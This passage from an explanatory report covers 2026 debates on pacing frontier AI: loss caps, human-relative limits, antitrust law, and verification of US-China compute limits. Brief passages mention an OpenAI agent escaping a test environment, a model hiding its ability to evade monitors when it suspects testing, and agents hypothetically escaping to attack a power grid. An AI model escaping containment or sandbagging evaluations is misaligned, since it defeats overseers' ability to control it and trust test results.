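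Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed OpenAI's openness, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One drawback is that loss measures only pretraining, so it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning afterwards. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

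| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet similarly had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat with almost no downside. They could change how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). For instance, a company might train a model more on mathematics and code, making it worse at predicting the ordinary prose in a shared test but better at AI research. A secret test with many kinds of text would make this harder.

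A cap could make AI less safe, and this objection should worry its supporters most. If companies can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of automatically scored practice tasks, and it has evidence that flawed tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the time under a cap to find better training methods, and might then advance very quickly when the limit rose.

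Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov doesn't know whether the leading closed models behave the same way, but if they do, six months of progress would take about a year under a cap. Companies would also move money and researchers into whatever the cap didn't cover, so it could slow progress less than this.

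None of this refutes Pachocki's whole proposal, since he wanted to combine loss with other measurements. Kaplan wants three: a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outsiders working inside the companies would check the results. The two companies are closer than they might seem from the headlines, and both have now published data they used to keep secret.

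Kaplan's measures have weaknesses too. A developer could hold back the last stage of training to keep a model's score under the limit, then finish it quickly once the limit rose. A model that suspects it is being tested might hide its ability to evade monitors. Anthropic estimated its own research speed-up at just below the factor of 2 in its safety policy, and a result that close to a threshold can depend heavily on judgment. Using several measures still makes cheating harder, because a trick that lowers one score may not affect the others.

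### Limits relative to human ability

On November 30, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

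The proposal addresses the right problem, because people lose control when they can no longer understand or stop what an AI system is doing, whatever its test scores. If monitoring improved slowly, the limit would rise slowly. Altman and Brockman also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control, and they think every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

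But the gap between people and AI is hard to measure. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Researchers at Redwood Research found in 2022 that even small language models were better than people at predicting the next token. On that scale, AI passed human ability years ago, while it was still much worse than people at most intellectual work. Perplexity can rank models against each other, but it can't measure how far ahead of people they are.

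The limit would also be easy to stretch. If "human capabilities" include what people can do with AI assistants, each new model makes people more capable and so justifies a higher limit for the next. Developers also increasingly use AI to monitor AI, so a company could claim that people were still in control when they were reading summaries written by a system they couldn't check. A strict version of the rule would have to specify which people count, what tools they may use, and what they must be able to detect.

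Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers complied, or what would happen if a developer didn't. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, more bluntly calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

### When slowing down together is illegal

A company may slow down on its own, but agreeing with its rivals to do so may break American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids any "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, though courts interpret this as covering only agreements that restrain trade unreasonably. An agreement doesn't have to be written, and courts can infer one from what companies say and do.

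Courts condemn some agreements, such as those between competitors to fix prices or restrict output, without asking about their effects. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A promise by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to release no model above a certain capability could look like an agreement to restrict output. The companies would reply that it was a safety standard and should be judged by the rule of reason.

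Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that competitors can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

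Authorities have also acted against agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing not to compete on equipment that reduced exhaust pollution, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for a similar agreement about cleaning diesel fumes. An AI agreement might protect the public, whereas those agreements hurt it, but AI companies still have good reason to worry about competition law. In the US, customers can also sue for three times their losses, and executives can go to prison in the clearest cases.

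The legal risk depends on what the companies do:

| Action | Likely position under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| A company delays its own model | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Companies jointly ask Congress for a speed limit | Protected, even if the law would help them |
| Companies publish perplexity scores or methods for testing safety | Usually lawful |
| Companies agree on a safety standard | A court would probably weigh its effects |
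| Companies agree to wait 60 days or stay under a cap | Serious risk |

Antitrust law may be why the proposals are worded so carefully. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one that companies could adopt individually, each setting the same limits. That is lawful if each company decides independently, but weaker, because no company has promised the others anything. Publicly inviting rivals to cooperate also carries some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive described on a call with investors how the company would end a price war if its rival cooperated.

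Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A competition lawsuit that same month challenged the companies' talk of pacing, and the Trump administration refused a request for an exemption. Approval from officials would not necessarily have protected the companies. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies were liable for raising prices together even if government employees had known about the scheme and tacitly approved it. In the White House accord, companies agreed to develop standards and best practices. Altman says discussing perplexity could further those goals, and it probably could, but the accord is not a law and gives the companies no immunity.

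Companies still have several legal ways to coordinate. The most secure is a statute, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue, though customers and state governments could still sue after a favourable reply. A 1984 law gives joint research ventures some protection. Courts must judge a venture by its effects on competition (the "rule of reason") instead of treating it as automatically illegal, and if the companies have notified the government, people who sue can recover only their actual losses. This law would suit shared safety research better than an agreement to slow development.

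The Defense Production Act comes closest to an existing exemption. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies to meet national defence needs, and gives companies that follow them a legal defence against competition claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Using it to slow AI development would require an administration that wanted to do so, and lawyers would dispute whether holding technology back counts as national defence.

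### "Slow down yourselves"

David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, challenged the companies to act alone if they were so worried. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically implies that Altman could do something about the pace himself.

They are partly right. Competition law doesn't prevent OpenAI from delaying a model, and a chief executive who asks for limits without accepting any himself is not very convincing. But a company can sincerely want a common limit that it would refuse to adopt alone, like the companies in Gan's model. It can still take smaller steps on its own, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have now taken some.

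Other critics suspect that the companies have commercial motives. Scientific American pointed out that Anthropic's June call for a pause came days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. A company that warns its product may soon be able to improve itself is also advertising that product effectively. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train".

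This criticism is more persuasive for warnings than for delays. Talking about danger can make a company look powerful without putting it at a disadvantage, but postponing a training run gives rivals an opportunity. A joint limit would also hurt the leaders most, since followers could catch up while the leaders waited. The choice of measure deserves more suspicion, because a company could favour the one that restricted it least. OpenAI doesn't seem to have done this, since its recent progress has included large gains in pretraining, which a cap on perplexity would restrict.

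Other critics think the companies have promised far too little. Amodei hoped in September for an extra year or two, but by the calculation above, a 14-day wait might provide two to seven days per model. Even if Anthropic repeated its six-week delay every year, it would need more than eight years to gain one extra year. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

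Amodei asks for laws that go further than what Anthropic has accepted voluntarily. His November proposals would let a government block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. He presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards that system, and says the company hopes to formalise them over time. Until it does, it can drop them, as it dropped its earlier promise to pause.

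### What has slowed so far

By early December 2026, two companies had delayed some of their work. OpenAI paused training in September after one of its agents escaped from a test environment, and Anthropic postponed a pretraining run. No two developers had adopted a common limit. Neither Google nor xAI had announced a comparable delay, although Hassabis and Musk had endorsed pacing.

Public measurements show no slowdown in capabilities. METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and OpenAI's loss curve was still falling steeply. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so its pause delayed progress by weeks or months at most. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 by early December, about the same interval as before.

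Anthropic's delay can't appear in these figures yet, because a model that starts pretraining in January won't reach the public until later in 2027. Even then, outsiders won't know from the release date how much time the delay added. The METR staff inside Anthropic could make a better estimate if they can see the old and new schedules and records of what the company's researchers and chips did during the delay.

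## Can rival states verify limits on AI?

METR can see Anthropic's schedules because Anthropic lets METR's staff in. China would hardly accept an American nonprofit's word that American companies had slowed down, and the United States wouldn't accept a Chinese evaluator's word about Moonshot. An agreement between the two countries needs checks that work even if the state under inspection is trying to cheat and the inspectors are trying to steal its secrets.

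*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines what inspectors would need to check compliance with a few simple rules. The most familiar is a cap on the size of training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of evidence that inspectors could combine.

### Why inspectors would count chips

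Baker and colleagues think compute is easier for inspectors to account for than algorithms or electricity, because frontier development takes thousands of specialised chips that someone has to buy, house and cool for months. An algorithm fits on a memory stick, and electricity has many other uses.

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a fairly small number of factories could therefore count nearly every new chip. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today, and that this will probably remain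 true for some years.

The size of a training run is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be. Scher and Thiergart would rather restrict dangerous development directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of each developer's safety case. They use size instead because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to write a standard for direct restrictions.

### How many chips a large run needs

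California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.78 million seconds. A run of 10^26 operations then needs

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000 chips.

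By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, a site that size draws about 32 megawatts, enough for more than 20,000 American homes. A state could use fewer chips for longer, but 10,000 would take over nine months and 1,000 about eight years, so at this threshold inspectors are looking for a large site.

### Finding the chips

States would first declare what they own. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart say this could start immediately if governments allowed it.

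Chips could also help show roughly where they are. A server in a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres from the server. Inspectors wouldn't need to enter the building or learn exactly where it was. But anyone who extracted the key could use another device to sign replies in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection before states could rely on this.

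Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, but chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for. If those chips were all as fast as an H100, they could do about 30 runs of 10^26 operations at the same time. Most of them probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has asked about their chips, but an agreement would have to start with this gap in its records.

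Governments could test verification methods on chip export controls, since American officials already need to know whether chips sold abroad are still where the buyer said they would be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses inspecting data centres by video, checking whether a buyer's declared use fits its line of business, and auditing how much compute cloud companies supply to each customer. A method that fails for export controls would probably also fail for a treaty, because a state would have much more to gain by cheating.

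### Confirming what declared chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to check that nobody is using them for a forbidden run. One method is *compute accounting*. The owner logs every job, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared work to see whether they get the same results. Inspectors can leave some chip time unexplained, as long as they can show it is too short for a forbidden run.

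At the speed assumed above, 10^26 operations take 69 million chip-hours, however many chips share the work. A data centre with 50,000 chips has 108 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If inspectors confirm just over a third of them, too few remain for a forbidden run in that period. They would need to confirm more if a run could continue into the next period. Lower limits need much more accurate records, because inspectors would have to confirm about 94% of the hours for a limit of 10^25 operations and more than 99% for 10^24.

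Large owners also need better records than small ones. Dean and Larsen (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that, with extra safeguards, audits of how companies use their compute could be accurate to within about 6%, even when a company has strong reasons to cheat. On a million chips over 90 days, even that margin would be 130 million chip-hours, enough for nearly two runs of 10^26 operations.

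Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by restricting the connections between chips. Chips constantly exchange huge quantities of numbers during training, whereas a model answering users mostly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still serve customers, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together. This requires only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't need to see the owner's code. The main weakness of this approach is that researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication.

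If all of this leaves too much doubt, the owner can switch the chips off and inspectors can confirm that they stay off. This is expensive but requires no new technology.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden ones is the part of verification most likely to fail as limits get lower. They think satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. Below that, the smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. Small data centres are also hard to identify from power records, because many other buildings use as much electricity.

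Proposed limits fall on both sides of that line. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would ban training above 10^27 operations, while Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban it above 10^25. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a limit of 10^24 as part of an agreement led by the United States and China to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so.

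| Limit on a training run | Source of the limit | H100s needed for 90 days | Could satellites find a single site this size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 320,000 | Very probably |
| 10^26 | California's law | 32,000 | Probably, unless a state hid it well |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 3,200 | Probably not |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | 320 | No |

The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure is for a site that nobody is trying to hide. If a state works hard at concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest of these would be difficult to hide. A state might also split a training run among several smaller sites.

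There has been little research on data centres in unusual places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes undersea data centres as a suggested way to evade a treaty. According to the paper, nobody had seriously investigated whether inspectors could detect them, and it was unclear whether they could be large enough to train a frontier model. Baker and colleagues add that few companies know how to build one, so a government that hired such a company would reveal its secret to the company's staff.

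For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. If inspectors account for every new chip as it leaves the factory, they have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Untracked chips then matter less as they wear out and newer ones outperform them.

### Checking that evaluations are authentic

An agreement might also require each state to test its models for dangerous abilities and report the results. A state could cheat by testing a harmless model and using a different one, or by inventing the scores.

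Inspectors can use a *hash*, a short code that a program calculates from a file, to detect whether a model was switched after testing. Changing even one number in the file changes the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. If the hash of the weights that testers examined matches the hash of the weights in use, the two models are the same. Inspectors can make this comparison without seeing the weights, but they have to trust the computer that calculates the hashes.

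Confidential computing, a security feature in some recent AI chips, is meant to let one state test another's AI model in a way both can trust. Both sides approve a test program in advance, and the chip runs only that program on encrypted data and signs the result. The inspected state can't change the test, and the inspectors can't copy the model. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But that was a pilot among willing partners, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a government with large resources.

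An authentic test result may still be weak evidence of how a model normally behaves, because a signature can't show what the model would have done if it hadn't picked up signs of a test. Proving that a rival ran an agreed test is easier than agreeing on a test that would produce useful evidence.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers. They designed each layer so that, if it worked perfectly, it could verify an agreement on its own.

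| Layer | How it works | How it could fail | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips run only approved system software and sign records of their work | Hidden flaws let the owner falsify the records | Basic versions exist, but probably wouldn't stop a major state |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data moving between chips | Taps miss some traffic, or analysts can't recognise disguised work | Pilots exist, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
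| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power, heat and similar signals, which analysts compare with the declared work | Forbidden work fits within the measurement error | The sensors can be simple, but the analysis is unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to inspectors in confidence | Only a few loyal people know about the violation | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff lie convincingly | Could start soon |
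| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | The host keeps its secrets, or other states don't believe the evidence | Already in use, though nobody knows how well it would work |

Security features in the chips could give the most exact information, because the chip itself records which code and data it used. They also have the worst security problems. Baker and colleagues mention that a graduate student broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 weaknesses in its own and a competitor's security technologies in 2024. Owners usually can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and replacing all 20.2 million of today's frontier chips at that price would cost about $600 billion. The United States and China would also each have to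 trust chips designed by the other's companies.

Some proposals would make chips stop working unless they regularly receive permission. This would enforce the rules as well as check compliance, even at a hidden site. But whoever grants permission could switch off another country's AI in a dispute, so Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such action.

Taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because they are separate from the AI chips. States can add them to chips they already own, and can agree on a design simple enough for both sides to take apart and examine. But inspectors have to work out from the outside what a chip is doing. Suppose a company declares a job that should take its chips six days, but the sensors show that they ran at full power for ten. Either the company's software is inefficient or the chips spent four days on something else,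 and inspectors need a good model of how AI chips behave to tell which. Baker and colleagues estimate that accurate accounting might need a device for every chip, or far fewer if inspectors accept a larger margin of error.

The layers that depend on people need much less preparation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and any of them might disclose a violation. A programme could show staff what their employer had declared, so that they would recognise a lie, and give them regular private meetings with inspectors. But evidence from staff gets weaker as AI replaces researchers, because a secret project could then involve fewer people than GPT-4 did. It would still need people to build and maintain the data centre, though they might not know what it was for.

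### How the layers cover for one another

A state can break the rule by lying about what its declared chips did, reporting a violation accurately and hoping that nobody notices, doing undeclared work on declared chips, or using undeclared chips. A rational cheater will choose the method least likely to be caught, so the verification system is only about as reliable as its weakest check.

Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting a violation at a declared data centre and a 30% chance of finding a hidden one. The state will build a hidden one, and better sensors in the declared centres won't help. Now add a whistleblower programme with a 40% chance of exposing the hidden site. If the two chances are independent, detection rises to

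1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 58%.

An intelligence agency with another independent 40% chance of detecting a violation would raise the combined chance to 75%. None of these methods is very reliable alone, but a government that expected serious consequences would have to be quite reckless to accept those odds.

The layers also make one another harder to defeat. A state that wanted to tamper with its chips might need engineers to find a flaw or alter a design, and those engineers could tell inspectors. An expert in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing design.

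But some layers would tend to fail together, which makes the true figure lower than 75%. Whistleblowing, interviews and informants all become less useful if only a dozen carefully chosen people know about a project. Taps and sensors both rely on secure computers that each side trusts for analysis, and a flaw in those computers could defeat both. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", which seems fair for sensors and informants but too optimistic for all six.

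### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

The host state has good reason to keep inspectors out, because inspectors with full access could steal what they read. A frontier developer's weights and code are among its most valuable possessions, and its records contain customers' private conversations.

One solution is what Baker and colleagues call a *trusted cluster*, a small computing centre that both sides control. The inspectors supply and operate the computers, so they can trust the results. The host controls the building, searches everyone who leaves and limits how much information can get out. The host brings in its records and model, the inspectors run their tests, and the only output may be the word "pass" or "fail".

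Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a way to decide which records go there. It works as follows:

1. A device on every cable into or out of the data centre calculates hashes of the data that passes.
2. The inspectors receive only the hashes. An optical splitter gives the host a copy of everything that goes to them, so the host can check that nothing else is leaking out.
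3. The host stores the original data.
4. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the host has to produce the matching data inside the trusted cluster.
5. Computers there repeat the work and check that it matches what the host declared.

The host can't alter its records afterwards, because the hashes would no longer match. It also can't predict which ones the inspectors will choose. If a fraction p of the records is false, a random sample of k records contains at least one false record with probability

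1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one record in a thousand is false, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record. The inspectors need the same sample size whether there are a million records or a trillion, so they can leave nearly all of the host's data unexamined.

This works only if they can recognise a false record. Repeating an AI computation on different equipment can give slightly different results, and a cheat could try to hide information in those differences. The design is meant to prevent the owner from secretly getting the results of a forbidden run out of the data centre, but it doesn't stop the run itself. It also assumes that guards or cameras make sure there are no other cables or radio links.

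*Zero-knowledge proofs* could, in principle, replace the trusted cluster. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer could prove that it had followed a declared training procedure while keeping the model and data secret. Inspectors would only have to check the proof. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured six systems for producing these proofs and found that they still require a lot of computation. Special hardware might help, but inspectors would also need another way to detect work that the developer hadn't declared.

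### When less compute is enough

The threshold calculation assumed that a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 32,000 chips for 90 days this year would need about 5,400 next year and 900 the year after. After eight months, the run would need fewer than 10,000 chips, the smallest number that satellites can reliably find.

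Kaplan's December disclosure, summarised in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), implies that a ban on training runs above 10^26 operations would have allowed most of the Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposals that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones may have used more. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that developers would still need about 10^26 to match it with the better methods of late 2026. If he is right, a limit of 10^26 would restrict the very best models for only a few more months. Another user thought the disclosure made secret projects easier than supporters of a pause had assumed.

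Governments could lower the limit. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had been recommending a regulatory threshold of 10^25 operations since June, even though this might affect Anthropic more than most developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. A threshold of 10^25 makes sense for a national law, because officials can demand records from companies they already know about, but it is harder to use in a treaty. At a sixfold yearly gain, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress, and a run of 10^25 operations needs only 3,200 chips, few enough that a rival might not find them.

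Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 would last longer. They also propose monitoring any group of chips at least as powerful as 16 H100s. Gathering chips into monitored sites would let inspectors watch even these small groups. But inspectors would then have to cover many universities and ordinary companies, and the monitoring would work only if states first found nearly all the existing chips.

Dean and Larsen propose limiting the share of its compute that a company may spend on making AI more capable, rather than the size of any one training run. In their example, this share falls from 66% to 20%. Developers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so the limit would slow the efficiency gains that make other limits obsolete. If we apply Cotra's simple model of research to that cut and keep labour the same, research output falls by about 45%. It is difficult to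 decide which work counts towards the limit, because researchers can also learn how to improve a model from an experiment on how to monitor it.

Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on compute can work indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that governments have time to understand new dangers and prepare defences before many others can build such models. This aim is more modest than preventing dangerous AI forever, but more believable, and even an extra two years could be valuable if governments used them well.

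### What exists and what would take years

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one promising device in less than two years. This secure, tamper-resistant processor would sit beside an AI chip and record what is in the chip's memory, and states could add it to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart thought the vast majority of other methods would need years of research first. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration of their gateway in a few months, but they want the final system to work in data centres with 100,000 chips or more.

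The engineering company Amodo is now building a verification system that taps the network of one rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of its computations, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The startup Lucid Computing operates racks of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Its tests should be especially useful because designers are poor judges of whether a determined opponent could defeat their device.

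Researchers from both countries have also started to work together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, divide the options into human oversight, technical proof and controls on infrastructure, and discuss how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. They say the methods vary in maturity and need more testing. It matters who does this testing, because neither government is likely to rely on a device it first saw when the other side delivered it.

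Funding has been tiny compared with the task. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for the kind of device that Scher and Thiergart describe, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware after 2025 announcements. Nobody has published a convincing price for a complete system. The largest costs would probably be installing millions of devices or replacing insecure chips, and these costs depend on how much error the two sides would accept.

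Several essential parts don't exist yet, including a trusted cluster that the American and Chinese governments both accept, a reliable way to recognise disguised work from network data, and chip security that a major state can't break. If developing them takes two more years, the example's figure of 32,000 chips will have fallen to about 900. Governments that wanted an agreement sooner would have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras, informants and switched-off chips. Scher and Thiergart think such physical access can often make up for missing technology, but it requires a state to let its rival's inspectors into its most valuable data centres.

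## Would rival states agree to limits and keep them?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit its development or to admit each other's inspectors.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and made little progress. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the US to lift its controls on chip exports. Two years later, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing to try again. The new talks began in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

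Xi visited Washington later that month. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, which include a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House published the same two commitments. But nobody explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. By mid-November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

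Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side, expected the United States and China to share methods for testing AI models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither country has promised to slow its AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to set basic safety rules, but neither government published any rules. The next day Bessent announced on television that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. China's official account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither agreement and records only Xi's call to keep AI under human control and Trump's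 wish to cooperate on "super intelligence".

Bessent's wording shows why a written text matters. In the interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first described a rule covering "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later one covering any "major military operation". A defence system that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. In November 2024, by contrast, the US and Chinese governments put in writing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

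The incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If AI agents escaped from an American company's test and attacked a Chinese power grid, China might treat the accident as an act of war unless it quickly received a believable explanation. But the US government can pass on only what it knows, and companies don't always report incidents quickly. OpenAI, for example, took 84 days to tell Australia about one.

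### Proposals for a wider agreement

Britain has proposed a compact on AI among the G20, a group of large economies whose leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Its members include the United States and China, as well as South Korea, Japan and the European Union, which are important to the chip supply chain. Taiwan, home to the chipmaker TSMC, is not a member. The G20 has no inspectors and can't enforce its declarations, so a compact could set common expectations but would need another body to check compliance.

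China proposed a permanent institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in 2025 and launched it in Shanghai in July 2026. China presents the organisation largely as a way to coordinate rules and share the technology with developing countries. Such sharing is part of making AI benefit everyone, and a deal between two leading powers could easily neglect it. But some people in Washington see the organisation as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips and minerals.

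At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His opposition makes a strong G20 agreement unlikely for now, though it doesn't rule out a deal between the United States and China.

### Can democracies slow only by as much as they lead?

Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley argue that democracies can safely slow AI development only while they are ahead. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the Americans gain as much time for safety work as China needs to catch up.

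Suppose American companies lead China by L months and cut their speed to a fraction s of what it was. China catches up after L/(1 − s) months. With a three-month lead, China catches up in six months if the Americans halve their speed, and in three if they stop completely. Either way, the Americans are three months behind their original schedule when China catches up.

A lead of three to seven months is too short to provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain while keeping the United States ahead. To get a full year, the United States would have to widen its lead or persuade China to slow down too.

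American companies could take some extra caution and keep their lead. A US law that delayed them all by two months would still leave every one of them ahead of Moonshot, so competition with China is a poor reason to reject it. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) observes that American companies often blame China for the race, although they seem to put the most pressure on one another.

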